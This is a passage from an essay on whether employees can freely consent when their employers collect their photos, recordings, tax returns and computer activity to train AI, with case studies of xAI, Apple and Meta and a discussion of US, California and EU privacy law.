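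The firm, not the manager, then makes the request by posting a notice on its intranet, which employees can ignore. This is similar to the flyers that NIH permits and much less direct than a message to eight people in a shared channel. The University of Utah allows emailed invitations only to employees who have already agreed to receive them, and the company could keep a similar list. The manager doesn't mention the project, because even a cheerful reminder would carry her authority.

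The notice explains what the pictures are for, who will hold them and for how long. It states that neither joining nor refusing will affect anyone's job, and gives the number of someone outside the company who can answer questions. There is no consent meeting, so no observer is needed.

Keeping participants' identities from the employer is the most important change and the hardest to get right. It can work even when the employer passes on the invitations. In the Australian trial planned in *A Brief Workplace Training Program to Support Help-Seeking for Mental Ill-Health*, managers and human-resources staff email the invitations but can't see participants' data or find out who joined.

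Photographs are hard to anonymise because a code number doesn't disguise a face. If Niamh's manager opens the test set, she will recognise her own team and notice who is missing. So the recruitment firm should keep the pictures, run the tests itself and send back only the scores. Any engineers who have to look at individual failures should be people who don't supervise any of the volunteers. The firm should also pay participants directly, since payroll records would reveal who took part, and report numbers only for the whole company, not for each team.

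An equal alternative lets people refuse to take part without being penalized. US federal guidance on students, reproduced in Commonwealth University's *IRB FAQs*, allows extra credit for joining a study only if students can earn the same credit through non-research work that takes comparable time and effort. The company could offer the same small payment for half an hour spent either supplying photographs or marking errors in generated pictures of imaginary people. Niamh could choose the second without losing anything, and she might enjoy helping that way.

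The payment should cover people's time and inconvenience, which the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP, 2013) describes as a common reason for paying participants. A payment of €20 for half an hour would do this. Keeping the sum small won't remove the pressure on employees, for the reasons Millum and Garnett gave, but the company can then afford to pay the same for the alternative task.

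Finally, volunteers need a way to withdraw. Each gets a link that sends a request to the recruitment firm, which deletes the files without telling the manager. Volunteers who withdraw keep the €20. The manager never knew they had joined, so withdrawing draws no attention.

Niamh would probably read the notice, decide not to provide pictures of her face, and go back to work. The company would then have twenty fewer pictures, and if it can't accept that, it should not have called the request voluntary.

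The redesign doesn't remove every pressure. If the chief executive announces at a company meeting that everybody should pitch in, a discreet notice on the intranet won't undo that pressure. It is also hard to hide who took part when a characteristic is rare. If only one employee has the skin tone or accent the company wants, anyone who sees that the test set includes it will guess whose it is, so the company should find several such people elsewhere before accepting her data. The redesign is much less useful when the company already holds an employee's messages or can record her screen.

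## What happened when xAI and Apple asked staff for faces, voices and personal records?

xAI and Apple have made real requests like the fictional one for Niamh's twenty photographs. xAI asked staff for recordings of their faces and voices in 2025 and for their tax returns in 2026. Apple had employees test Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone by recognising its owner's face. Much of the evidence comes from leaked documents, or from a former Apple employee in a legal dispute with the company, so parts of both stories are still allegations.

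### Project Skippy

xAI employs AI tutors, who train its chatbot Grok by doing tasks such as rating its answers. At a staff meeting in April 2025, a company lawyer told a group of tutors that xAI was developing avatars, animated characters that Grok's users could talk to. To teach the avatars to act like human beings, xAI needed biometric data from employees. The Wall Street Journal described the meeting that November, in a report quoted in MediaPost's *Musk Reportedly Used Employees' Biometric Data To Train xAI Companion*. xAI called the work Project Skippy.

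Business Insider had already reported on Skippy in July, after seeing internal documents and Slack messages, and *xAI workers balked over training request to help "give Grok a face"* (Belanger, 2025) summarises its findings. xAI asked the more than 200 employees who took part to record conversations of 15 to 30 minutes, in which one person played a Grok user and the other a "host". It wanted "imperfect data", because a model trained only on very clear video might recognise a narrower range of expressions. To provoke expressions, it suggested questions such as "How do you secretly manipulate people to get your way?", so tutors who answered honestly gave xAI some of their private opinions as well as footage of their faces.

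Before the April meeting, xAI had asked the tutors to sign a form. According to Gizmodo's *xAI Employees Were Reportedly Compelled to Give Biometric Data*, it gave the company a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, sub-licensable, royalty-free" licence over their faces and voices. *xAI used employee biometric data to train Elon Musk’s AI girlfriend* adds that xAI could reproduce and distribute them. Because the licence is perpetual, it continues after a tutor leaves the job. "Sub-licensable" means xAI can pass its rights to other companies, and "royalty-free" means it owes the tutor nothing for each use. Only the "non-exclusive" term favours tutors, who can still license their own faces to others.

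xAI described a much narrower use of the recordings to staff. Belanger reports that it promised to use the videos "solely" for training, to keep them inside the company and "not to create a digital version of you". But a lead engineer confirmed at an introductory meeting that the company "might eventually use" the data to build "avatars of people". These statements may be consistent, because an avatar could reproduce a tutor's way of smiling without looking like her. However, it is unclear why xAI needed a licence it could pass on to others if it planned to keep the videos to itself. In a dispute, a court would usually give the signed licence more weight than a reassurance at a meeting.

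About three months after the April meeting, xAI released Ani, an anime-style companion that users could dress in lingerie and prompt to make explicit sexual comments. Business Insider's documents did not show whether xAI had used the employees' recordings to help train Ani. The Journal reported that it had, and that some of the employees disliked how sexualised the character was.

The tutors had some warning that their work might involve sexual material. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* that xAI asked its human data team that spring to sign a waiver pledging to work with profane and sexual content. But the waiver was about what employees would have to look at, and a tutor could accept that as part of her job and still object to xAI using her expressions in a character like Ani.

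### Could the tutors say no?

At the April meeting, one employee asked the project leader to state "explicitly, for the record" whether staff could opt out. The leader invited anyone with concerns to contact the people listed on the second slide, according to The Hans India's *Elon Musk’s xAI Faces Backlash Over Biometric Data Use for Flirtatious Chatbot*. MediaPost instead describes the question as whether people could reverse a decision they had already made, which the leader's reply did not answer either.

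A week later, xAI told the tutors in a notice that they would "actively participate in gathering or providing data", for example by recording audio or joining video sessions. The company described such data as "a job requirement to advance xAI's mission".

Yet Belanger reports that dozens of employees raised concerns, and that some refused to sign the form and confirmed on Slack that they had opted out. They worried that xAI might make their likenesses say things they had never said, and were uneasy about giving it "perpetual" access. Belanger mentions no penalty for refusing.

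Both reports could be right. Some people may have opted out before the notice, or xAI may not have enforced it strictly. The notice also covered data collection in general, so a tutor might have been able to satisfy it with some other recording. But a tutor who read it could reasonably conclude that refusing would mean failing to do her job.

Under Wertheimer's test, whether that was a threat depends on what xAI owed her. Most private employers in the United States can change people's duties and dismiss them without giving a reason, so xAI could argue that it never owed any tutor a job without recordings. The tutors could reply that they had agreed to rate a chatbot's answers, and that granting a licence to their faces is different in kind from taking on a new task. The tutors' argument seems ethically stronger, though it may not have helped them in court.

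The project leader's failure to answer is harder to defend than either a yes or a no. xAI might have lost some recordings if the leader had said yes, but even a no would have told the tutors where they stood and let them decide whether to stay. Without an answer, tutors who wanted to know whether they could refuse had to tell the company they were thinking about it.

xAI did not respond to Belanger's request for comment. Its spokesperson's reply to a question about the Journal's report was "Legacy Media Lies", which does not identify an error.

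### Illinois and the compulsory signature

Several American states restrict the collection of biometric data without consent. The best known of these laws is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which covers fingerprints, voiceprints, retina and iris scans, and scans of hand or face geometry. Before collecting any of these, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and must get a "written release".

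The Act defines a written release as informed written consent, but in employment it also accepts "a release executed by an employee as a condition of employment". An Illinois employer can therefore require an applicant to sign to get the job, and her signature still counts as a written release. Under the GDPR, the same requirement would be a strong reason to conclude that she had not consented freely.

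If Skippy had taken place in Illinois, calling the data a job requirement would not have invalidated the tutors' releases. The Act might not have covered the videos, though. It excludes photographs, but courts have let people sue over face measurements that software took from photographs, so coverage would depend largely on what xAI did with the recordings. The Act also applies only when the relevant events happen mainly in Illinois.

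The Act does limit what a company can do after it has the signature. The company must publish a schedule for destroying the data, and must destroy them once they have served their purpose or within three years of its last dealings with the person, whichever comes first. It may not sell the data or otherwise profit from them, even with the person's permission. xAI's perpetual, sub-licensable licence would be hard to reconcile with these rules if it covered scans of face geometry. People can sue without proving harm, and can recover at least $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

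This approach has some merit, because an employee who has to sign can at least find out what her employer is collecting, and some of her protections apply whether or not she felt able to refuse. But her signature is closer to an acknowledgement than to consent, because under the Act, if she objects to the collection itself, she has to choose between handing over her face data and losing her job.

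### A tax return for $420

In March 2026, xAI's managers offered employees $420 for their completed tax returns and supporting documents, from that year or the year before. Volunteers would also get early access to X Money, the payments service Elon Musk is building. xAI wanted to improve Grok's tax skills before the US filing deadline of 15 April, according to internal chats seen by Bloomberg, whose story Accounting Today republished in full as *Musk's xAI fails to pay staff $420 for giving their tax returns*.

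This request looks much more voluntary than Skippy. Managers asked for volunteers, and the story describes no pressure on anyone who ignored the offer. xAI also looked into hiring accountants and data annotators, so it didn't need any particular employee's return. People on engineers' salaries could presumably do without the $420.

A tax return reveals far more than a video. In the US, it contains a person's salary, dependants, address, financial accounts and Social Security number, as The Next Web's *Musk’s xAI promised employees $420 for their tax data* (2026) points out. An employer already has some of this information, but it doesn't usually know what an employee's husband earns, or what the couple spent on doctors, which the return shows if they deduct medical expenses. If they file jointly, half of the private information may belong to the husband, who doesn't work for xAI and whose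 wife can't consent for him.

xAI soon extended the offer to employees' family and friends, provided that they had used an accountant and not AI to prepare their taxes. It promised to pay them too. These people had no career at xAI to protect, so in one way they were freer than the staff. But if an employee asked her brother for his return, he would be refusing his sister and not a company, which many people would find awkward.

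xAI still had not paid the money by 18 May, when Bloomberg published *XAI Fails to Pay Staff $420 for Giving Their Tax Returns* (2026). Some staff who asked about it learned that the manager in charge of the programme had left. According to The Next Web, the payment was probably overlooked in the reorganisation after SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February. This is plausible because xAI did eventually pay an earlier bonus, after a delay. It had promised the 20% bonus in late 2025 to staff who recorded their screens for Macrohard, a project to imitate a whole company with AI agents.

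Whether the late payment affects the employees' consent depends on why it was late. If xAI never meant to pay, it got the returns by deception, which usually invalidates consent. If it forgot, their consent was probably valid and xAI owes them $420. Even then, they could fairly ask it to stop using the returns until it had paid.

### Apple's social hour

The fullest account of Apple's face testing comes from Ashley Gjøvik, who managed engineering programmes there from 2015 until Apple fired her in 2021. She sent it in June 2023 to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which had asked for evidence on workplace surveillance. Her submission, *Information for OSTP on Automated Worker Surveillance and Management*, quotes internal emails and web pages, but much of it relies on her memory.

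Apple's Gobbler app, later renamed Glimmer, took photographs and videos on employees' iPhones when it detected a face. On 3 August 2017, an engineering manager emailed staff asking them to use the app and upload what it recorded. "All data that has your face in it is good data," he wrote. Gjøvik thought the email was weird and ignored it.

Four days later she received another, with the subject "Social Hour Study: You're Invited!" She says that it did not mention Face ID and that she took it for a compulsory social event. It did warn off people taking medicines that make them sensitive to light, and it asked her to review and sign an informed consent form. She had signed hundreds of documents at Apple to get into rooms and do her job, so she signed this one. As far as she can tell, she never received a copy.

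Gjøvik describes arriving at a fenced enclosure in a hot car park, with security cameras and at least one armed guard. The enclosure had music and a makeshift bar. A member of the security staff told the four or five employees there to enrol in Face ID and complete about a dozen tasks, such as photographing themselves in sunglasses, before they could leave. Apple was having trouble with Face ID in direct sunlight. Gjøvik says she wanted to go but was afraid of how the guard would react.

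If her account is accurate, Apple's consent process failed badly, since research participants should be able to leave whenever they like. It is less clear whether Apple also failed to inform her, because the invitation had asked her to read the form and she doesn't describe what was in it. If the form explained the Face ID tests, Apple could say that it had given her the information. But a company that overloads its staff with paperwork and then calls a study a social hour should expect some of them to sign without reading.

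Gjøvik says that after this session the app was always on her iPhone, logged itself back in when she logged out, and took pictures of her in her bathroom at home, including one of her washing her face without clothes on. According to the Apple documents she quotes, employees could preview images and choose to donate them. An engineer said in 2019 that the app started at 2 a.m. each day to upload logs containing no personal information. If so, Apple would not have received the bathroom pictures unless she sent them. She suspected that Apple could access them through the management software on staff phones, but gives no evidence that it did. Even if the pictures never left her phone, an app that silently photographs someone in her bathroom invades her privacy.

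Apple employees may have felt obliged to take part without being ordered to. Gjøvik writes that Apple pressed its research and development staff to "live on" one device for both work and private life, sent emails urging her to install newer test software, and mentioned her testing in her annual review. In an August 2021 article that she cites, The Verge reported that two employees confirmed that taking part in studies like Gobbler was encouraged and "even expected". However, Gjøvik ignored the first email and doesn't report any consequences.

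Al Franken, then a US senator, asked Apple where it got the billion images it had used to develop Face ID. Apple replied in October 2017 that it had used more than a billion images, including some from studies "conducted with the participants' informed consent". Biometric Update's *Ex-employee accuses Apple of training iPhone biometrics by violating staff privacy* notes that he got no direct answer. Gjøvik claims that the images came from employees. Some may have, but her own session took place only five weeks before Apple unveiled Face ID, so it probably contributed little to the first version.

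Apple also treated countries differently. The August 2017 email listed the EU among the study's locations, "but not France or Germany". Another internal page limited uploads to the United States, Canada and Israel because of data privacy laws, and a third restricted the app to staff working in the United States. Gjøvik calls the exclusion of France and Germany a written admission that the testing would have been illegal there, which goes too far, because a cautious company may avoid a country simply because its law is uncertain. But someone at Apple evidently thought that employees in Germany had rights that employees in California lacked.

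### What came of the complaints

Apple fired Gjøvik on 9 September 2021, ten days after The Verge published its article. According to Turner's *Whistleblower Launches Privacy Complaint Against Apple*, the company said it fired her for breaking its rules against leaking confidential information. She says Apple later told the US Department of Labor that the leak included her public posts about the face testing. She believes Apple was retaliating for her recent complaints to federal agencies about safety and labour violations.

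She also argues that Apple can't claim its employees consented to practices it fired her for protesting. This doesn't quite follow, because firing someone for publishing internal material is different from firing them for declining to take part. But the secrecy rules do make consent harder, because an employee who can't describe a study to a friend or an outside lawyer has to judge it alone or ask colleagues, who have the same employer.

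In April 2022, news outlets reported that Gjøvik had complained to privacy regulators in Britain, France, Belgium and Ireland. Decision Marketing's headline, *Whistleblower claims trigger GDPR probes into Apple*, overstates what followed. According to the article, the British and French regulators confirmed only that they had received the complaint, and the Irish regulator would not comment on individual cases. Britain's regulator told Turner that it would "assess the information provided". Biometric Update reported that the British and French authorities were investigating, but neither of these statements confirms that. Gjøvik also complained in Germany, and by June 2023 she thought her case had progressed further there than in the United States.

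By then, her charges had been pending with American agencies for nearly two years. The Department of Labor was considering her claim that Apple had retaliated against her for whistleblowing. She also had charges before the National Labor Relations Board, which protects workers' right to act together. In January 2023, she writes, the Board found merit in five charges from Apple's corporate employees, meaning its staff thought there was enough evidence to pursue them. In autumn 2024 the Board's regional office issued a formal complaint against Apple over its confidentiality and conduct rules, in a case Gjøvik had started. Neither step was a ruling on whether the face testing was lawful or whether anyone had freely agreed to it.

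### What refusing would have involved

The tutors risked the most by refusing, because xAI had told them that providing the data was a job requirement. Someone who declined to submit a tax return gave up $420 and early access to a payments app. An Apple employee who refused might have lost nothing or received a slightly worse annual review, and had no reliable way to find out which. This uncertainty probably got Apple more participants than an honest statement that the study was optional would have.

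The requests also differed in how conspicuous a refusal was. Tutors who refused had to decline to sign a form or tell someone on Slack that they were opting out, so xAI knew who had refused. The tax offer asked for volunteers, so anyone who did nothing was one of many. Apple's first email was just as easy to ignore, but once Gjøvik was inside the enclosure, she could refuse only by asking a guard to let her out. Employers who want free consent should follow the tax offer's example and let people refuse by doing nothing.

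All three permissions were broad. xAI's licence to the tutors' faces was the broadest, since it had no end date and covered distribution by other companies. xAI managers told staff that the tax returns were for training Grok, but The Next Web asks what promises they made about handling the data, and Bloomberg's story mentions none. Apple told employees in internal guidance that their face data could be used for "many other things" besides training, without naming them, so an employee who wanted to help Face ID work in bright sunlight couldn't tell what else she was agreeing to.

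Withdrawing consent would have been difficult in every case. A tutor who had signed a perpetual licence could ask xAI to delete her videos. California, where xAI is based, has since 2023 given employees of larger companies a right to request deletion, with many exceptions. But deleting the videos would not undo any training already done with them. Someone who wanted her tax return back would have had to find whoever had replaced the departed manager. Gjøvik says she repeatedly tried to turn Gobbler off, and that it attempted to access her personal iPhone even after Apple had fired her.

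## What happened when Meta recorded its staff's computer use to train AI?

In April 2026 Meta told its US staff that it was installing software on their work computers to record them as they worked. It planned to use the records from the project, called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), to train agents that can operate ordinary office programs. Carolan reported that an internal memo told employees they could help "simply by doing their daily work". An employee can ignore an email asking for data such as a tax return, but she can't ignore software that records her as she works.

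The tool logged keystrokes, clicks and mouse movements and took occasional screenshots. According to Entrepreneur's *This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable*, it covered contingent workers as well as full-time employees, and ran on approved programs and websites, including Gmail, Google Chat and the programming tool VS Code. Meta said that it would not track phones, that it had safeguards for sensitive content, and that it would use the data only to train AI, not to judge anyone's performance.

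### A pop-up nobody could refuse

A pop-up on each laptop asked the employee to enable the tool. The most popular comment under the announcement asked how to opt out. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, answered that there was "no option to opt out of this on your work provided laptop", and colleagues responded with crying and angry emojis.

Clicking the pop-up was not consent in any useful sense, because employees weren't allowed to refuse. They got notice, so they knew about the recording and could act on that knowledge. The pop-up may have had a technical purpose, since Apple's operating system, for example, asks the user before it lets a program record the screen.

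Bosworth was at least clear, unlike xAI's project leader. Knowing about the recording also let staff protect themselves a little. When employees worried that the tool would record their health or financial information in Gmail, Bosworth suggested not checking personal email on a work computer, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't help an engineer whose private information is in her work email, for example because she has to write to human resources about a medical leave.

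Employees who expect their employer to check laptops for viruses or stolen files don't necessarily expect it to train AI on their work. Meta could argue that its staff accepted monitoring when they took the job, since a source told Business Insider that the company had monitored activity on its machines in some form for years. Carolan objects that Meta treated the data as part of people's existing jobs, although the data are very valuable to the company apart from the work they describe.

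Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave that objection some support when he explained why the company wanted to record its own staff. In leaked audio described in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, he said that models learn from watching smart people, and that Meta's employees were significantly more intelligent on average than the contractors it could hire for the work. Contractors would have been paid for the recordings. xAI had promised a 20% bonus to staff who recorded their screens, but nobody reported a similar offer at Meta.

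His argument is a reason to record employees, but a weak reason to record all of them.

### What did the tool record?

The project was larger than the announcement suggested. On 29 May, Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters that MCI drew on more than 200 apps and websites, which Meta confirmed was about right. Some employees complained that MCI had used up their monthly home internet allowance within days.

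One employee analysed the tool's log files with Claude's help, and others replicated her analysis. She found that Meta had attached MCI to its existing security software, which gave MCI access to code changes, web addresses, anything people copied and pasted, and when their computers went to sleep and woke up. She also found that MCI stored this data unencrypted, and less securely than the security software did. With that much data, she wrote, Meta could build "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job".

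Two colleagues told Reuters that her post later disappeared. Dave Arnold, a Meta spokesperson, called the post's conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but would not address its claims or say whether the company had removed it. He said that MCI focused on how people interact with computers, not on what was on their screens.

Other employees got the same results, so the logs probably did contain what she described, though they can't show what Meta meant to do with it. But Zuckerberg's remark fits her account better than it fits the announcement, which described choosing from dropdown menus. Anyone can show a model how to pick an item from a menu, but the person's intelligence matters much more if the model is supposed to learn which item to pick and what to do next.

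An engineer might be happy to teach a model to use menus but object to teaching it her job. If the analysis was right, she could not tell from the April notice which she was doing.

According to WIRED, more than 1,600 employees had signed a petition against the programme by the end of May, warning that collecting the data created a risk of "breaches and unauthorized disclosure". One engineer wrote in a widely shared note that recording her screen for training without her consent felt like an invasion of privacy and amounted to exploitation.

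### Thirty minutes at a time

In early June, Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta's AI division, wrote in a memo that employees could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request exemptions, according to RTÉ's *Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*. He said he remained confident in the original privacy protections but had heard that people wanted more control.

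An employee could pause the recording before a planned private task, such as booking a doctor's appointment. But if her husband unexpectedly messaged her about his test results while she was fixing a bug, the tool could capture the message before she paused it. Pausing also didn't help someone who objected to training the model at all, because the tool would resume recording her ordinary work half an hour later.

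Employees had to request a lasting exemption. The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* reported that the memo did not explain how Meta would decide on these requests. Quartz (2026) reported that full exemptions were for people with limited internet bandwidth, sensitive work or no reliable way to charge a laptop. On those criteria, an employee could not get an exemption just for thinking the programme was wrong.

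Requesting an exemption has much the same drawback as the European right to object, because the employee needs a reason that her employer will accept. An opt-out that requires no reason or approval avoids this problem, but Meta did not offer one.

### The leak

On 22 June a Meta engineer warned colleagues that anyone in the company could open data that MCI had collected. WIRED reported that the exposed data filled 45,000 database tables and included private conversations, transcriptions and performance data. HR Brew, citing Quartz, reported that it also included one employee's tax and medical records. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. Bosworth acknowledged that the programme had fallen short of the standards in its privacy review.

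Meta then suspended MCI altogether, and told the press before it told its staff, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*. An employee quoted in Rollet and Dixit's *Meta pauses an AI training program that tracks employees' keystrokes* (2026) saw no sign of malicious access but was "incensed" that Meta hadn't locked down the data as it had promised.

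The leak also casts doubt on one of Meta's safeguards. In a question-and-answer document for staff, the company had said it would "dissociate" the records from information identifying employees, so nobody could look up or delete a particular person's data. But chats and tax returns usually contain names, so a colleague who opens a file may still recognise the employee, even though the company can't find her records to delete them. Meta may have planned to strip out more later. Under the safeguard as Meta described it, though, employees lost the ability to have their data deleted in exchange for only partial protection.

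If Meta had asked for consent in April and an engineer had agreed because she trusted the promised safeguards, she would have decided based on false information, even if everyone involved had been honest. It would be fair for Meta to ask her again before recording anything more.

### What would "optional" mean?

MCI was still suspended in mid-September, when Business Standard reported that participation would be optional if Meta brought it back. More than 1,800 employees had signed the petition by then, and its organisers wanted the company to scrap the programme for good. Meta had not said how it had used the data it already held, or whether it had trained models on them.

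An "optional" tool could record everyone except those who opt out, or only those who opt in. The difference matters most for people who are busy, nervous or unaware of the setting, since they will usually leave it unchanged. The phone experiments by Sommers and Bohns suggest that many people go along with a request because refusing is awkward. An opt-in lets them refuse without saying anything to anyone.

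An opt-in would probably still give Meta plenty of data. If 40,000 employees were eligible and one in twenty volunteered, the company could learn from 2,000 people's working days. The volunteers might not be typical employees, but Zuckerberg wanted good examples rather than representative ones. Meta could pay them for the extra use of their work, as long as it kept their names from their managers and didn't set teams a target for joining. A director who congratulates a team on its 90% participation implicitly criticizes the 10% who didn't join.

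Giving employees a choice about future recording also doesn't settle what happens to the recordings from April to June. If Meta really can't tell whose recordings are whose, it can't remove only those of employees who would have refused. It would have to delete everything or keep the data of people who never had a choice.

### Layoffs and replacements

In the week that news of MCI broke, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and leave 6,000 open positions unfilled. Carolan thinks there are serious questions about whether employees can really consent in such circumstances.

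At first the layoffs made little difference to consent, because Meta wasn't asking for it. They did make it harder for an employee to quit over the recording, since she would be looking for work alongside thousands of former colleagues. Layoffs would affect consent much more if the programme were optional. An engineer who had just watched her team shrink might volunteer because she wanted to look cooperative before the next round, and European regulators would treat her fear as a reason to doubt that she had consented freely. A company that wanted to be sure consent was free could wait until the layoffs were over before asking.

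A lawsuit that 26 Meta employees filed in July in federal court in Oakland, California, gives staff another reason to worry. The plaintiffs allege that Meta used AI systems, keystroke and activity data, and figures on how much staff used AI to help choose whom to lay off, and that it disproportionately chose people on medical, parental or family leave (Fortune, 2026). An employee on leave types nothing, so a system that treated activity as a sign of good work would rate her badly. Meta said that the claims "lack merit", according to *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers* (Mion, 2026).

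These are allegations, and Meta announced MCI only shortly before the layoffs. Data collected after the announcement could hardly have shown a long pattern of anyone's work, which makes any claim based on MCI harder to support. But according to HRD's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*, the complaint describes MCI as a monitoring programme that Meta deployed before announcing it. Using such data to choose people for redundancy would break Meta's promise not to use them to judge performance. Employees have no easy way to check whether Meta kept that promise, so someone deciding whether to opt in would have to trust the company.

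Many employees also feared that they were training their own replacements. Bosworth had written of a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. This fear is more about what employees would be agreeing to than about pressure to agree. People can freely agree to train a replacement, as an engineer might before she retires or in return for generous severance. But they need to know that they are doing so, and they wouldn't learn that from a request for help with dropdown menus.

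Even a well-informed employee might reasonably take a bonus for her recordings while wishing that nobody else would, since opting out wouldn't save her job. If thousands of her colleagues reasoned the same way, together they would supply the data for an agent that none of them wanted, although each might have consented freely. Individual consent can't solve this problem, however good the consent form is, which is one reason employees might prefer to bargain as a group.

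Carolan discusses a related term from the law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa, "captured capital", which means data that workers give up involuntarily or under coercion and that firms use to automate their workplaces. Meta's first version of MCI seems to fit this definition, if it leads to automation. A genuine opt-in might not, because workers would provide the data voluntarily.

### Messages from people who never agreed

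Suppose Niamh, in Dublin, messages a colleague in California whose computer runs a tool like MCI. She complains about her manager and mentions that she is pregnant. The tool isn't on her computer, but it captures what appears on her colleague's screen.

Meta confirmed in a document for staff that the tool would capture emails and chats between an American employee who had it and someone abroad. Arnold told Reuters that Meta had notified its employees outside the US. This let them be careful about what they wrote, but to avoid the tool completely they would have had to stop writing to American colleagues, which is hard in a global company. A notice to staff also doesn't reach people outside the company who may well write to the same inbox, such as a customer in Munich or an employee's mother.

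The American colleague can't consent for any of them, even if she is delighted to take part. An opt-in wouldn't fix this, because each volunteer's recordings would include messages from people who had not volunteered.

Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at noyb, told Reuters that even limited or indirect capture of European employees' data could break the GDPR. She argued that people had written their messages to do their jobs, and that feeding those messages into an AI model was incompatible with that purpose. She also expected a dispute over whether the capture was "incidental" or counted as monitoring.

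Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU, that neither European employees' data nor the recording of screen content fell within the tool's "primary purpose". That may well be true, but Meta could still have been collecting both kinds of data, and the GDPR has no general exception for personal data that a company picks up while looking for something else. The stated purpose also counts against Meta to some extent, because if the company only needed to know how people click and type, it could have blurred the text of messages before storing anything.

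Reuters noted that European law requires companies to be able to look up and delete a person's data. But under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that can show it is unable to identify someone in its records doesn't have to collect extra information just to answer that person's request. The person can still supply the information herself. Niamh could send the company the exact sentence she wrote and ask it to search for it, and if the company's text is searchable, it would find it hard to explain why it couldn't.

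As of 1 June, the Irish regulator had not opened a formal investigation, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026). Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties had called for one.

### Why US law mostly allows this

Under American law, whether monitoring is legal generally depends on whether employees knew about it, not whether they could refuse it. The Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches applies to the government, including as an employer, but not to private companies. The main federal statute, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, makes it illegal to intercept other people's electronic communications but has exceptions that help employers.

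The most important exception is consent. Courts have often inferred it when an employee knew about the monitoring and kept using the system. They have been less willing to do so when she knew only that her employer might monitor her. A clear notice, or a click on a pop-up, therefore helps a company in an American court even if the employee had no real choice. Only one party to a message has to consent, so the employee's consent also covers what Niamh wrote to her.

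Another exception lets the provider of a communications service look at messages stored on that service, and it often covers an employer that runs its own email system. It doesn't let the employer log in to an employee's personal account with another company.

Employees can also sue over highly offensive intrusions into their privacy. To win, they usually have to show that they reasonably expected privacy, and an employer can weaken that expectation by announcing that it records everything. Connecticut, Delaware and New York require private employers to give notice of electronic monitoring, but none of them requires employers to let anyone decline it. New York also requires employers to get a written acknowledgement from new employees.

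Employers can also dismiss most American employees without a reason, so an employer can usually require staff to accept monitoring or leave.

### What California adds

California, where Meta has its headquarters, goes further than most states in protecting workers' privacy. The California Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered employees of larger companies since 2023. Employers must tell employees what kinds of information they collect, why, and how long they will keep it. They may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to their purposes. Employees can ask to see, correct or delete their information, and employers may not retaliate against them for asking.

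But the Act doesn't let them refuse the collection. They can stop a company from selling their information or sharing it for certain kinds of advertising, but neither right covers training the company's own models. They can sometimes limit the use of sensitive information, which includes account passwords, immigration status, and the contents of messages not meant for the company. This right could matter to Meta's employees, who had worried about the tool capturing passwords and immigration documents. However, it has exceptions and is hard to use against software that records whatever is on the screen.

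The Act also doesn't require a company to link records back to a person if it doesn't keep them in a form that identifies anyone. Meta could rely on this in response to a deletion request, but only if the records were no longer personal information. That would be hard to argue for files containing employees' private conversations and tax records.

Regulations in force since January 2026 require companies to assess the risks before they begin certain kinds of processing, including most uses of sensitive information. The company does the assessment itself and doesn't need its employees' approval. From January 2027, employers that use automated systems to make decisions such as dismissals without meaningful human involvement must also tell the people affected beforehand. Employees generally can't sue under the Act except over some data breaches, so they depend on the state's privacy regulator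 or attorney general to enforce the rest.

California's constitution protects privacy against private companies as well as the government, but employers can still win privacy cases. In 2009 the state's Supreme Court decided a case about a children's home that had hidden a camera in two employees' office to find out who was viewing pornography there at night. The court accepted that the home had intruded on the employees' privacy but ruled in the home's favour, because the surveillance was limited and had a legitimate purpose. MCI was much less limited, since it ran throughout the working day on most employees' computers, but Meta told them about it.

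People who write to Meta's staff may be better protected than the staff themselves. California's wiretapping law requires the consent of everyone involved in a communication, while federal law requires the consent of only one person. Niamh could argue that her colleague's click did not count as her own consent. She would have to persuade a court both that the law applies to software that captures a message on the recipient's screen and that it protects someone writing from Dublin, and neither is certain.

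The employees whose home internet allowance ran out have a simpler claim, because California requires employers to reimburse necessary work expenses, which could include the cost of the extra data.

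## Are testing and red-teaming simply part of the job?

Companies have long paid people to test software, so an employer can more easily justify asking staff for an afternoon of testing than for their keystrokes or photographs. Testing is lawful, the company pays for the time, and an employment contract lets managers decide much of what staff do in that time.

That usually settles the matter. If Niamh's manager tells her to spend Tuesday checking whether the image model draws hands properly, she can't fairly object just because she would rather write code. On Wertheimer's test, the manager could even warn her that refusing will count against her, since the company doesn't owe anyone a good review for work they won't do. If she could refuse every test that bored her, a colleague who likes the tests no better would have to do them.

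Red-teaming can be unpleasant, but that doesn't obviously put it outside the job. Nurses clean infected wounds, and detectives look at photographs of murders. If a company wants to know whether its chatbot would encourage a suicidal teenager, somebody has to write as that teenager and read the replies.

But nurses and detectives chose those professions knowing roughly what they involve. A person hired as a red-teamer may have done the same. An engineer whose manager moves her to the red team has not, and neither has an accountant who gets an email asking all staff to help test a chatbot.

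### Who tests before release?

Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) write in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that large companies have dedicated red teams, but engineers also test products throughout development, and outsiders do a lot of the work. OpenAI enlisted more than 50 experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Anthropic paid several hundred crowdworkers (people who do small tasks online) to make an early model misbehave. At the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023, over 2,000 volunteers tried to do the same to several companies' models.

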